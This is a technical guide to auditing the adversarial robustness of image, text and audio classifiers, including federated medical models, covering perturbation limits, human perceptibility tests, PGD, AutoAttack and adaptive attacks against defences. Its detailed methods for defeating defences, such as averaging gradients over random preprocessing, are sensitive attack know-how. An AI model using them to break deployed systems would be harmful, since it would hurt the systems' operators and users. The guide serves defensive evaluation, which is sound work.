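A model's robustness score depends on how much the tester may change its inputs. Fime, Samiha and colleagues (2026), in *Secure yet fragile*, ran the same attack at three strengths on a federated model that classifies images of bowel tissue. The model's accuracy was 85% on the original images, 38% when the attack could change each pixel value by up to 0.01, 20% at 0.03 and 12% at 0.05. Because a vendor could quote whichever of these numbers it liked, the auditor should set the limits, and write down the reasons for them, before running any attack.

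A limit on input changes should take into account whether a person would still give the altered input its original label and whether they would notice the change. A sticker on a stop sign, for example, is noticeable but doesn't change the label. The label matters in every audit, because a model that changes its answer when the correct answer changes has made no mistake. Whether people would notice the change matters only if someone looks at the inputs. A radiologist who reads every scan might spot a strange texture, but nobody looks at most of the messages that pass through a spam filter, so a spam audit can allow visible changes.

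### Norms for images

Most image tests limit the $\ell_\infty$ or $\ell_2$ norm of the change $\delta$. Others limit the $\ell_0$ norm, which counts the values that changed. Here are three ways to alter a patch of four brightness values, in steps out of 255:

| Change to the four values | $\ell_0$ | $\ell_2$ | $\ell_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 8, 8, 8 | 4 | 16 | 8 |
| 16, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 16 | 16 |
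| 8, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 8 | 8 |

In a patch of four grayscale pixels, an $\ell_2$ limit of 16 lets an attacker brighten all four pixels by 8 each or a single pixel by 16. An $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8 lets the attacker change any number of the pixels by up to 8 each.

Some tests limit the $\ell_1$ norm, the sum of the sizes of all the changes, which lets an attacker concentrate the whole allowed change in a few conspicuous pixels. *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) proposes also capping the change to each value, and measures how much of the attack's success remains under that cap.

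Auditors can't copy a limit from one study to another without checking the image size and the range of pixel values. If every value changes by 0.05, the $\ell_2$ norm of the change is 2.8 for a 32 by 32 pixel colour image and 19.4 for a 224 by 224 one. A change of 0.05 is about 13 brightness steps if pixel values run from 0 to 1, but only about 6 if they run from −1 to 1, as they do after the preprocessing that Fime and colleagues describe.

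Changes to the same image can have equal norms but look very different. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) shows a photograph of a rose hip altered by noise, by motion blur and by stronger colours. Each change has an $\ell_\infty$ norm of 240/255, almost the largest possible, yet the picture still shows a rose hip. Another change with the same norm turns it into a picture of a different class.

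Attacks also differ in how visible they are at the same limit. In an experiment for *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), ten people each saw 40 images and picked the 20 that looked most altered. Four attacks had supplied ten images each, all with a limit of 16 brightness steps. People picked 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the other two. (All 40 images were altered, so the figures rank the attacks by visibility and aren't detection rates.)

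Muthukumar and colleagues propose a measure, projected displacement, that takes the direction of a change into account. A direction $u$ is unsafe if moving far enough along it changes the true label. Write $g(x,u)$ for the distance from image $x$ to that point. The measure is

$$d(x,\delta)=\max_{u\ \text{unsafe}}\ \frac{\max(\langle\delta,u\rangle,0)}{g(x,u)},$$

where $\langle\delta,u\rangle$ is how far the change goes in direction $u$. If the label changes after a distance of 10, a change of length 6 straight in that direction scores 0.6. A change of the same length at right angles to it scores 0, unless it leads towards some other class.

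In practice, the researchers estimate the unsafe directions from training images with other labels. A federation's server has no such images, so each client would have to compute the measure on its own data. A client whose images all have the same label could not estimate any unsafe directions.

### Perceptual measures

Perceptual measures are meant to track what people see more closely than norms do. The survey *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025) describes SSIM and LPIPS. SSIM (structural similarity) compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images and gives a score from −1 to 1, where 1 means identical. LPIPS compares the features that a neural network extracts from the two images, and a lower score means they are more alike.

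*RAID* (2025), a test set for detectors of AI-generated images, gives average scores for its own adversarial examples:

| $\ell_\infty$ limit | LPIPS | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 0.09 | 0.85 |
| 16/255 | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| 32/255 | 0.40 | 0.47 |

The paper avoids calling any of these changes imperceptible because a score measures distortion, not what a person would see. This caution is right, since such scores can rule out a badly distorted image but can't establish that nobody would notice a change.

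Attackers can also fool learned measures. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, tested measures on a task where people had chosen which of two images looked more like a reference image. A measure based on CLIP, a widely used network trained on images and captions, matched people's choices 85.1% of the time. After an attack that changed the reference image by at most 4/255, that fell to 0.0%.

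The proposed fix is to train the network on adversarial examples first, which raised the measure's agreement with people to 91.1% without an attack and 71.8% under attack. But on a second dataset of small image patches with blur, noise and similar damage, the improved measure agreed with people only 20.3% of the time under attack. An auditor is more likely to encounter images with that kind of damage than high-resolution synthetic images like those in the first dataset.

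*Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) reports nine measures of input change together, because measures give conflicting results and attackers can optimise against them. An easier precaution is to always judge an attack by a different measure from the one used to limit it.

### Asking people whether they notice

*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) introduces a protocol for testing whether people notice altered images. Participants first pass a colour-blindness test and a practice round. Each then rates 50 real and 50 altered images from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"), with six attention checks mixed in.

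Fazlija and colleagues use an equivalence test, which requires positive evidence that the average ratings of real and altered images differ by less than a set margin, here 0.2 points. An ordinary significance test may detect no difference just because too few people took part, yet people often mistake that result for evidence that the ratings match.

One study tested six attacks that change colours or redraw parts of an image, with 346 participants in total, and none passed. The least noticeable attack, AdvPP, averaged −0.52, compared with 0.59 for real images, a gap more than five times the margin. AdvPP fooled the model on only 8% of images, while the most noticeable attack fooled it on 92%. The model had been adversarially trained, so the attacks may have needed bigger changes than they would against an ordinary model.

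Automatic measures were poor substitutes for these ratings. Of 15 measures that compare an altered image with its original, even the best rarely correlated above 0.3 with people's judgements. The language model GPT-4o was a passable first screen for some attacks, but it rated only 29% of AdvPP's images negatively.

A full study with 50 participants cost about £215, which is little compared with the cost of a wrong release decision. But for medical images, the raters should be clinicians who know what a normal scan looks like.

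Simple detection studies need a comparison with unaltered images. In another test for *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks*, people identified 42% of altered images at a limit of 16 brightness steps and 27.4% at 8. To interpret these figures, readers need to know what share of unaltered images the same people called altered, because someone who randomly called 42% of all images altered would also identify about 42% of the altered ones.

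### Federated medical images

Fime and colleagues used three public datasets: CT images of organs, microscope images of bowel tissue, and microscope images of kidney cells. They simulated five clients, each with data mostly from one class, and trained for 50 rounds. All models used CLIP's image encoder with its weights frozen, so training changed only the part that turns the encoder's output into a diagnosis.

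The study compared four federated methods. Federated averaging (FedAvg) and FedProx give all clients the same model. The other two personalise part of the model. FedPer gives each client its own final layer, and FedBN gives each client its own normalisation layers.

The attacker had white-box access and used four attacks: FGSM, a one-step gradient sign attack; PGD; BIM, a version of PGD without the random start; and MI-FGSM, a version that carries part of each step's direction into the next.

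The researchers counted a change as imperceptible if the average SSIM was at least 0.85. These were the scores, which were nearly identical for all four methods:

| Limit per pixel value | CT organs | Bowel tissue | Kidney cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (weak) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 0.03 (medium) | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 (strong) | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.64 |

By this standard, the strong attack is visible on every dataset and the medium attack is visible on kidney cells, although the paper elsewhere calls its changes imperceptible in general. The same limit can therefore be acceptable for one hospital's images and too loose for another's, so an audit should set a separate limit for each kind of data. The 0.85 threshold also needs support from clinicians, but the study reports no clinician ratings.

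The weak attack passes in every case and was enough to defeat most of the models. The table gives each model's percentage accuracy on clean images and its lowest percentage accuracy under any of the four attacks at the 0.01 limit.

| Method | CT organs: clean | CT organs: attacked | Bowel tissue: clean | Bowel tissue: attacked | Kidney cells: clean | Kidney cells: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
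| FedAvg | 90.1 | 66.3 | 84.7 | 28.5 | 59.0 | 2.3 |
| FedProx | 76.1 | 5.6 | 75.5 | 5.0 | 46.0 | 0.0 |
| FedPer | 40.8 | 0.8 | 75.8 | 0.1 | 46.0 | 0.0 |
| FedBN | 72.9 | 2.8 | 72.9 | 1.2 | 41.7 | 0.0 |

FedAvg's results may still overstate its robustness. On CT images, its accuracy was 66.3% under one-step FGSM but 77.0% under PGD, which is normally the stronger attack. PGD's small step size is a likely explanation. Its ten steps of 0.0006 can move a pixel value by at most 0.006 from its starting point. At the medium setting, ten steps of 0.001 can cover only a third of the 0.03 limit. An auditor should check how much of the allowed change an attack used.

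Some other figures in the study may be wrong. On kidney cells, strong PGD cut FedAvg's accuracy to 0.0%, which should mean an attack success rate of 100%, but the paper reports 72.78%. On CT images, FedPer's results are identical to FedBN's under all four strong attacks, which looks like a copying error.

Fime and colleagues then tried two defences that are applied to each input at prediction time. CLIPure, which adjusts CLIP's internal description of an image to make it more like a clean image's, raised FedAvg's accuracy under strong PGD on CT images from 49.1% to 53.2%. Test-time counterattack, which adds a small change to the input to undo the attacker's, lowered FedAvg's accuracy under weak PGD on those images from 77.0% to 21.0%. On kidney cells, FedAvg's accuracy with this second defence was 32.07% under every attack at every strength, probably because the model gave every image the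 same label.

The ranking of the federated methods also isn't stable. When clients trained the whole CLIP encoder on CT images, FedBN kept 89.3% accuracy under strong PGD, while FedAvg had only 5.2% even under weak PGD. Undefended models rarely do as well as FedBN did here, so an auditor who got this result should suspect a faulty attack before trusting the model.

### Text

For text, auditors limit the number of characters or words that change, and also limit the change in meaning. Text has no natural $\varepsilon$ because words have no numerical scale like pixel brightness, which can change by as little as 1/255.

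Edit distance counts the single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) found that attacks limited to two edits could still change the meaning of requests to an image generator, for example by turning "bear" into "beer" or "stop" into "shop". The generator then correctly drew what the new words described. Forbidding edits that create a new dictionary word removed most such cases while still allowing typos.

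*Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) attacks language models that review scientific papers. To measure changes to these longer texts, it divides the number of changed characters by the average length of the original and altered texts. Its word-replacement attacks changed about 7% to 14% of the text.

Changing "no" to "a" in "The doctor found no sign of heart disease." reverses the sentence's meaning, but it replaces only one word in eight and takes two character edits, about 5% of the sentence's length. "The physician saw no trace of heart disease" keeps the original meaning but replaces three words in eight. An auditor who limits changes to 20% of words would therefore accept the reversed diagnosis and reject the harmless rewording.

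To limit changes in meaning, researchers usually convert both texts into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and compute their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}.$$

The simplest embedding has one entry for each word in the dictionary, which records how often that word occurs. The original and the reversed sentence share seven of their eight words, so their similarity is 0.875. The harmless rewording shares only five words with the original, so its similarity is 0.625. Modern embeddings place "doctor" close to "physician" and would score the rewording much higher, but a single "no" can still have little effect on the score.

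The similarity threshold also matters. *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (2025) reports similarity scores for statements rewritten to fool human judges. About 98% scored above 0.80, but only 66% scored above 0.90. Both thresholds look reasonable, but raising the limit from 0.80 to 0.90 would exclude about a third of the attacks.

*Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) describes an attack that did well on automatic scores in a competition. But when people read a sample of its output, they judged that only 7% of the texts kept their original meaning, while 63% had changed meaning and 30% were nonsense. The attack chose replacement words with a language model that predicts words that fit the context, and antonyms often do. Nearly all the sampled texts had targeted a model with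 adversarial training, so they may have needed unusually large changes. Even so, an audit that counted all of them as successful attacks would have badly underestimated the model's robustness.

Two proposals address this. *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (2026) counts an attack only if the rewrite passes a similarity threshold, a yes-or-no check that its core assertion is unchanged, and a check that it reads as coherent text. The yes-or-no check should catch the reversed diagnosis. *LBA* (2026) has GPT-4o label each altered text and reports how often that label matches the original. This is closer to what an audit needs to measure, but GPT-4o can make mistakes, and an attack that fools one language model may fool another.

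People should therefore read and label a sample of the successful attacks without seeing the originals or the model's answers. They should choose from the same set of labels as the model, because the same edit can be fair for one task and unfair for another. Changing "no" to "a" in the example changes the correct answer if the model decides whether a patient is ill. If the model only sends notes to departments, the sentence still belongs in cardiology, and sending it elsewhere is an error.

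### Audio

The usual limit for audio is the signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the average power of the original sound with that of the change:

$$\text{SNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{P_{\text{original}}}{P_{\text{change}}}\ \text{decibels (dB)}.$$

If the original has 500 times the power of the change, the ratio is $10\log_{10}500\approx27$ dB. A higher ratio means a quieter change, and each extra 10 dB cuts the change's power to a tenth.

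*TransferBreaker* (2026) used this 27 dB limit for attacks on speech recognition and tested them on about four hours of Polish speech. The altered speech scored 0.97 out of 1 on a standard measure of intelligibility, but only 3.0 out of about 4.5 on a measure of sound quality. The attack adds a steady hiss, which listeners may hear in the pauses between words.

A change that is weak compared with a recording's average power can still be stronger than the background sound in a pause. Suppose the change has a five-hundredth of the average power and the background sound has a thousandth. The change then has twice the power of the background, and the signal-to-noise ratio there is −3 dB. An auditor should therefore check the quietest parts of a recording as well as the average.

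A loud sound can hide a quieter one that is close to it in pitch and time. An attacker can use this effect, called psychoacoustic masking, to calculate how much power a change can have in each frequency band at each moment before people hear it. The change can be louder during a loud vowel but must be almost silent in a pause.

In earlier studies, people could still hear attacks that stayed below the calculated thresholds. Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, therefore lowered every threshold by 12 dB, to about a sixteenth of the power. Their attacks still made all four of the noise-removal models they tested turn clear speech into gibberish, though less reliably for Full-SubNet+.

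For the other three models, fifteen audio researchers then took an ABX test, in which the listener hears two versions of a clip and says which one a third clip matches. They averaged 59%, where guessing would give 50%. The difference wasn't statistically significant in the experimenters' main analysis, though they note that a less cautious test might have found it significant. By the standard that Fazlija and colleagues set for images, this result doesn't establish that the attack is inaudible.

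**Playback over the air.** An attacker who plays a sound through a loudspeaker must also account for the echoes the room adds before the sound reaches the microphone. Schwarzer and colleagues simulated this by applying a room's echo pattern to the speech and the attack together. The attack worked only after they relaxed their limit from 12 dB below the masking thresholds to 6 dB, and a slight crackling became audible.

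Real playback adds loudspeaker distortion, automatic volume control and compression, any of which could weaken the attack. If a product listens through a microphone, its auditor should play at least some of the attacks in a real room and measure the limit where a person would be listening.

**Transcription.** For speech recognition, the usual score is the word error rate,

$$\text{WER}=\frac{S+D+I}{N},$$

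where $S$, $D$ and $I$ count the substituted, missing and extra words, and $N$ is the number of words really spoken. If someone says "turn the kitchen lights off" and the system writes "turn the chicken lights on", two of the five words are wrong and the rate is 40%. Extra words can push it above 100%. Writing only "on" for "off" gives just 20% and still reverses the command, so an audit of a voice assistant should also count wrong actions.

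The same score works as a check on the attack. If people make many more mistakes transcribing the altered recording than the original, the attack has damaged the speech itself, and the system's errors are weaker evidence about its robustness.

Liu, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack*, asked 200 listeners to compare original and altered music clips. Signal-to-noise ratio correlated only weakly with their judgements (0.18 to 0.26), and the best existing measure reached 0.44. A new measure, PAMT, built on a network trained on music, reached 0.65.

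PAMT has the advantage that it can account for how the surrounding music hides or exposes a change. But the clips included changes of pitch and speed, which signal-to-noise ratio was never suited to measuring, and their noise was random rather than produced by a real attack. There is no evidence yet that PAMT would work for auditing speech systems.

### Federated audio studies

*Robust Federated Learning Against Adversarial Attacks for Speech Emotion Recognition* (Chang, Laridi and colleagues, 2022) is an early test of evasion attacks on a federated audio model. It used 9,365 recordings of 68 Italian speakers expressing seven emotions, and measured recall averaged over the emotions so that common ones didn't count for more. The FGSM and PGD attacks could change each value of a spectrogram, a picture of a sound's frequencies over time, by up to 0.05. DeepFool instead searched for the smallest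 change that would produce an error.

| Model and defence | No attack | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.08% | 20.82% | 9.96% | 2.96% |
| Ordinary training, random resizing and padding | 92.75% | 47.91% | 41.55% | 71.34% |
| Adversarial training against the same attack | 95.16–95.99% | 89.72% | 87.31% | 1.98% |
| Both | 94.56–95.32% | 90.15% | 89.20% | 72.32% |

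Random resizing and padding of the spectrogram worked best against DeepFool, whose tiny changes push an input just past the model's decision boundary. But the attacks weren't designed to get around the resizing, and an attacker who knew about it might do better.

*REVERB-FL* (Peechara and Sahay, 2025) studied attacks on training instead. Half of the clients altered their own training recordings but kept the correct labels. FGSM and PGD could change each spectrogram value by at most 0.02. As a defence, the server collected about 5% of all the data before training, then trained the model on this reserve set at the start and again after every round. In some versions, the server also added adversarial examples to the set.

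On recordings of spoken digits, with FGSM as the poisoning attack, federated averaging reached 82.1% accuracy when clients had similar data and 79.9% when they had non-IID data. With the reserve set and a mix of adversarial examples, it reached 96.4% and 96.3%. These are averages over ten splits of the data. A reserve set of clean recordings alone gave 96.3% in both cases, so the adversarial examples added almost nothing here.

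They helped more on city sounds such as sirens and drilling. Under PGD poisoning with similar client data, accuracy was 53.6% without the defence, 60.6% with clean reserve data and 66.8% with the mix.

The federated averaging baseline is less certain than it looks, because a separate table in the paper lists it at 94.2% on digits with non-IID data under the same FGSM poisoning, far above the 79.9% average. The defence also requires clients to share some of their raw recordings, which many federations were set up to avoid.

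The main difficulty for an audit of the finished model is that Peechara and Sahay measured accuracy on unaltered test recordings. Their "robust accuracy" shows how accurate the model remained after training on poisoned data, but an attacker who alters inputs after release might still make it fail.

Neither study reports a limit in decibels or a listening test, but a rough decibel estimate is possible for REVERB-FL. The spectrograms had an average power of about 1 after scaling, and a change of 0.02 to every value has a power of 0.0004. The original signal is therefore about 2,500 times as powerful as the change, a difference of about 34 dB, so the change is quieter overall than the attacks in *TransferBreaker*. But the limit is the same in silence as in speech, so people might still hear the change in pauses. An audit should turn altered spectrograms back into sound and have people listen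 to the result.

### Limits and checks to write into the audit plan

A numerical limit makes a test repeatable, and a human check shows whether the limit is reasonable. If it isn't, the auditor should tighten the limit or discard the invalid examples, then recalculate the scores. When data can't leave a client's site, the client's own staff can do the check there.

| Input | Limit and unit | Required human check |
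|---|---|---|
| Image, small changes everywhere | $\ell_\infty$, in brightness steps out of 255, at several strengths; SSIM and LPIPS (no unit) as extra filters | People label altered images without seeing the originals; if changes must go unnoticed, they also rate real and altered images, with a margin set in advance |
| Image, changes to a few pixels | $\ell_0$, as a number of values, with a cap on each change in brightness steps | The same, with particular attention to small details that decide the label |
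| Medical image | As above, with a separate limit for each type of scan | Clinicians confirm the diagnosis and say whether they would question the image |
| Text, typing errors | Edit distance in characters; no new dictionary words | Readers confirm that the intended words are still clear |
| Text, replaced words or rewriting | Percentage of words changed; cosine similarity, usually from 0 to 1; core assertion unchanged (yes or no) | Readers label the altered text for the model's own task, without seeing the original |
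| Audio file | Signal-to-noise ratio in dB, overall and in the quietest parts; distance below the masking thresholds in dB | ABX listening test with headphones |
| Audio through a loudspeaker | The same limits in dB, measured where a person would be listening | People listen in a real room |
| Speech for transcription | The audio limits above, plus the word error rate of human transcripts in per cent | People transcribe original and altered recordings and make about as many errors on both |

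## Running the attacks and reading the scores

When an attack fails, either the model is robust or someone set the attack up badly, and the score looks the same in both cases. An auditor therefore has to check the attacks as well as the model. A sensible order is:

1. Measure clean accuracy on the version of the model that people will use.
2. Run PGD with enough steps and several random starts.
3. Run AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks.
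4. Add attacks that use only the model's outputs, and adversarial examples made on other models.
5. Write attacks against the model's own defence, if it has one.
6. Combine the results input by input.

### Which version to test

A federation usually produces several models. The auditor should test the global model if anyone will use it unchanged, but its score can't be used for personalised models, which were slightly more robust to internal attacks in tests by Kim and colleagues. Each client should run the attacks on its own version.

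Phones often run a compressed model, with rounded weights or some weights removed. Compression can move the decision boundary in either direction, so the auditor needs to test the file that ships. If the compressed model also rounds its intermediate values, PGD may fail even if the model isn't robust, because a rounded value stays constant under a tiny change and then jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

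The auditor can avoid this problem by computing gradients on the uncompressed model and scoring the resulting examples on the compressed one. Clients can do the same, because they received uncompressed weights during training. If the compressed model looks much more robust than the original, the auditor should first suspect that the gradients are unreliable.

### Clean accuracy and PGD

The clean accuracy should match the developers' figure. A mismatch often means the test code scales the inputs differently, in which case $\varepsilon$ is wrong too.

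It also helps to know how accurate an undefended model would be, because otherwise a clean accuracy of 84% could represent a loss of 2 points or 10. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with undefended ones. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, the adversarially trained models were on average 12 points less accurate on clean images than the best undefended model, and 7.6 points less accurate than undefended models of the same or a similar design.

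PGD needs enough steps to use its whole budget. In *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, Pejo (2026) allowed each value of a CIFAR-10 image to change by 0.3 but took 40 steps of 0.007. Starting from the original image, these steps can change a value by at most 0.28. This shortfall is small, but it was much larger in the medical tests by Fime and colleagues.

The number of steps an attack needs varies by model. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, used between 100 and 10,000, depending on how long the attack took to converge. An auditor can keep doubling the number of steps until robust accuracy stops falling, then repeat the attack from several random starting points. An input counts as broken if any run succeeds.

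### AutoAttack

More steps don't help much if the step size is wrong or the loss gives no useful gradient. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, designed AutoAttack to avoid both problems without any tuning by the user. It runs four attacks:

- APGD-CE is PGD with an automatic step size and the usual cross-entropy loss. It starts with steps of $2\varepsilon$. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving, and then resumes from the best point so far.
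- APGD-DLR works in the same way with a different loss. It aims in turn at each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
- FAB looks for the smallest change that causes an error. It treats the decision boundary near the input as flat and moves towards it.
- Square Attack needs no gradients. It tries random changes, keeps those that help, and stops after 5,000 queries.

The second loss is there because cross-entropy can fail on a very confident model. A classifier gives each class a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. With $z_i$ for the logits and $p_i$ for the probabilities, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

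$$\nabla_x L=(p_y-1)\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{i\ne y}p_i\nabla_x z_i .$$

Suppose the correct class has a logit of 120 and the other two have 10 and −100. The runner-up's probability is about $e^{-110}$, or $10^{-48}$. 32-bit arithmetic rounds that to zero and the correct class's probability to exactly 1. Every term of the gradient is then zero, so PGD has no direction to follow. Dividing all the logits by 10 would restore the gradient without changing the model's predictions.

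The DLR loss (difference of logits ratio) avoids the problem by comparing logits directly:

$$\text{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}},$$

where $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the highest and third-highest logits. In the example it is −110/220, or −0.5, and it stays at −0.5 if someone divides all the logits by 10.

The choice of loss can determine whether a model appears robust. One defended CIFAR-10 model kept 89.48% accuracy under APGD-CE and 0.00% under APGD-DLR. The DLR loss requires at least three classes, and its targeted version requires at least four. For a spam filter or fraud detector with only two classes, the auditor has to use another loss, such as the difference between the two logits.

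Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models that make no random choices. They measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one model, and more than 10 points lower for 13. They describe AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence and don't claim it is the strongest possible attack.

### Attacks through outputs and from other models

Square Attack uses the model's class scores, so if a product shows only the final label, the auditor should add an attack that needs only labels. The transferred examples should come from the sources in the threat model: surrogates, copies of the global model from earlier rounds, and other clients' personalised models.

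These attacks simulate real attackers, and they also provide a check on the white-box results because they don't depend on the target's gradients. But a defence can mislead them. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) proposes altering what a model reveals so that an attacker who estimates a direction from queries gets one that is wrong in the same way each time. The attacker can't correct this by averaging many queries, which removes random noise but not a constant bias.

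A defence that alters the model's outputs may help against outsiders, but it does little against a client who has the weights and can run the model without the alteration. The auditor should test the model with and without the defence.

### Signs of false robustness

Gradient masking means that a model has adversarial examples but its gradients are useless for finding them. Athalye and colleagues describe three causes: operations with missing or incorrect gradients, random choices at prediction time, and very long computations in which gradients vanish or explode. Masking can also be accidental. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) cites a finding that TRADES, a popular form of adversarial training, masks gradients under some settings.

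The warning signs are results that shouldn't happen if the attacks work properly:

- A one-step attack beats a multi-step one. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) points this out in the published tests of a defence called Sabre, where accuracy was higher under 100 steps of PGD than under one step of FGSM.
- A black-box attack beats the white-box ones. Someone with the weights can run any black-box attack as well, so full access should never make an attacker weaker.
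- Accuracy stays above zero with unlimited $\varepsilon$. At that point, the attacker could replace every image with a picture of something else.
- A larger $\varepsilon$ doesn't increase the attack's success, although it permits every change that the smaller one did.
- Random search within the budget, with 100,000 points or more, finds errors that the gradient attack missed.
- More steps change nothing, and accuracy stays close to the clean figure.

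The last sign is ambiguous because an attack that has already found the worst point also stops improving. Rerunning the attack with other losses and new starting points can help tell the two cases apart.

One model that Croce and Hein tested shows the second sign. It keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero, which makes its outputs jump unpredictably. Its clean accuracy was 79.28%. FAB left that unchanged and APGD-DLR reduced it to 32.34%, but Square Attack, which had no access to the weights, reduced it to 20.44%.

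*Keep It Real* (2025) used the test with a large $\varepsilon$ on defences that compress an image before the model classifies it. Under 400 steps of PGD, every model failed except Hyperprior, which the paper attributes to gradient masking. This is a sound use of the test, but the paper also treats failure at a large $\varepsilon$ as evidence that robustness at a small one is real. That evidence is weaker, because a model that masks its gradients can still fail at a large $\varepsilon$.

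Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, give an example. They studied a defence that adds random noise inside a network and shows none of the five signs that Athalye and colleagues list (the ones above, except for extra steps). On 100 ImageNet classes with a budget of 4/255, one version raised accuracy under PGD from 50.94% to 60.38%. When the attack averaged 25 gradients at each step to cancel the noise, accuracy fell to 42.62%, lower than the undefended network's score under ordinary PGD. (The network had adversarial training in both cases.)

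These warning signs can also appear when the gradients are fine. For example, one-step FGSM can beat PGD if PGD's steps are too small. A warning sign therefore means the auditor should repair the test, but it doesn't identify the fault.

Pintor, Demetrio and Sotgiu (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, offer six automatic checks on whether an attack's search worked. Plotting the loss around a few inputs can also help. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) did this for a defence with random preprocessing and found a spiky surface with many places for a search to get stuck. The surface became much smoother when the randomness was switched off.

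Talluri's toolkit automates some of this screening. Talluri reports that 92% of the configurations the toolkit flagged had masked gradients, but an auditor can't tell from this figure how many masked configurations it missed.

### Attacks built for the model's defence

An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs after studying the defence. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues showed how much this matters by re-evaluating nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly. The other two defences met their published claims, and both used adversarial training.

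Two of their techniques are now standard. For a defence with an operation that has no useful gradient, the attacker runs the model normally but substitutes a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. If the operation is a filter that barely changes the image, the attacker can simply compute the gradient as if the filter did nothing. For a defence with random choices $r$, the attacker averages the gradient over many draws:

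$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb E_r[L(f_r(x),y)]\approx\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x L(f_{r_i}(x),y).$$

One of the nine defences resized and padded each image at random. Its designers had thought it computationally impossible to run a stronger attack that covered more of the random choices. An attack that averaged gradients over those choices cut the model's accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0%. The random resizing that Chang and colleagues applied to spectrograms needs the same test.

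By 2020, most designers of defences were testing their work with adaptive attacks, but often not well enough. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, got around all thirteen defences they examined. Many of the original tests had reused an attack used against an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. The successful attacks were usually simpler than those in the original papers.

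Their most practical advice is to ensure that a higher loss always means a better attack. For a model with a detector that rejects suspicious inputs, a loss might simply add how wrong the classifier is to how normal the input looks to the detector. An input that completely fools the classifier can then get a high loss even though the detector catches it. One alternative is to pick a real image from another class and change the input until the network represents the two in nearly the same way, which leaves the detector little basis for rejecting the input.

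This work is still needed. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that defences that use an image generator to clean up inputs had a robust accuracy of about 46.84% in one re-evaluation and 16.8% in a later one that controlled the generator's random choices. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) introduces an attack just for the family of defences that add dummy classes to the classifier.

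Tramèr and colleagues say that adaptive attacks can't be automated. The paper on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models, argues that standard attacks are mostly accurate enough if the leaderboard restricts which models it accepts. For instance, it excludes models whose gradients are zero. These positions are compatible. For an ordinary network with adversarial training, AutoAttack probably gives a good estimate, though Talluri cites a later attack that did better on 16 of 20 defended models. If the model has a filter, a detector or a random component, the auditor needs an adaptive attack.

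AI agents may take over part of this work. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that an agent could break 75% of defences written as exercises but only 13% of real ones. A stronger model broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the real defences. AI agents have become much more capable since early 2025, so it makes sense to let one try, but an agent's failure to break a defence doesn't prove that the defence works.

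### Combining results input by input

Different attacks often break different inputs. Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 inputs correctly. Attack A breaks 400 of the 900 and attack B breaks 350. If 210 inputs appear in both groups, the attacks together break 400 + 350 − 210 = 540.

| Attack | Inputs broken | Inputs still correct | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 400 | 500 | 50% |
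| B alone | 350 | 550 | 55% |
| A or B, whichever works | 540 | 360 | 36% |

The robust accuracy is 36%, because a real attacker can choose the attack that works on each input. As a formula, with $a(x_i)$ for the input that attack $a$ produces,

$$\text{robust accuracy}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{a}\ \mathbf 1\big[f(a(x_i))=y_i\big].$$

The lowest of the separate scores is 50%, but robust accuracy can't be calculated from the totals alone. It is 50% if B breaks only inputs that A also breaks, and 15% if the two attacks break entirely different inputs. In a federation, each client therefore has to combine the attack results for each of its own inputs before it reports a total.

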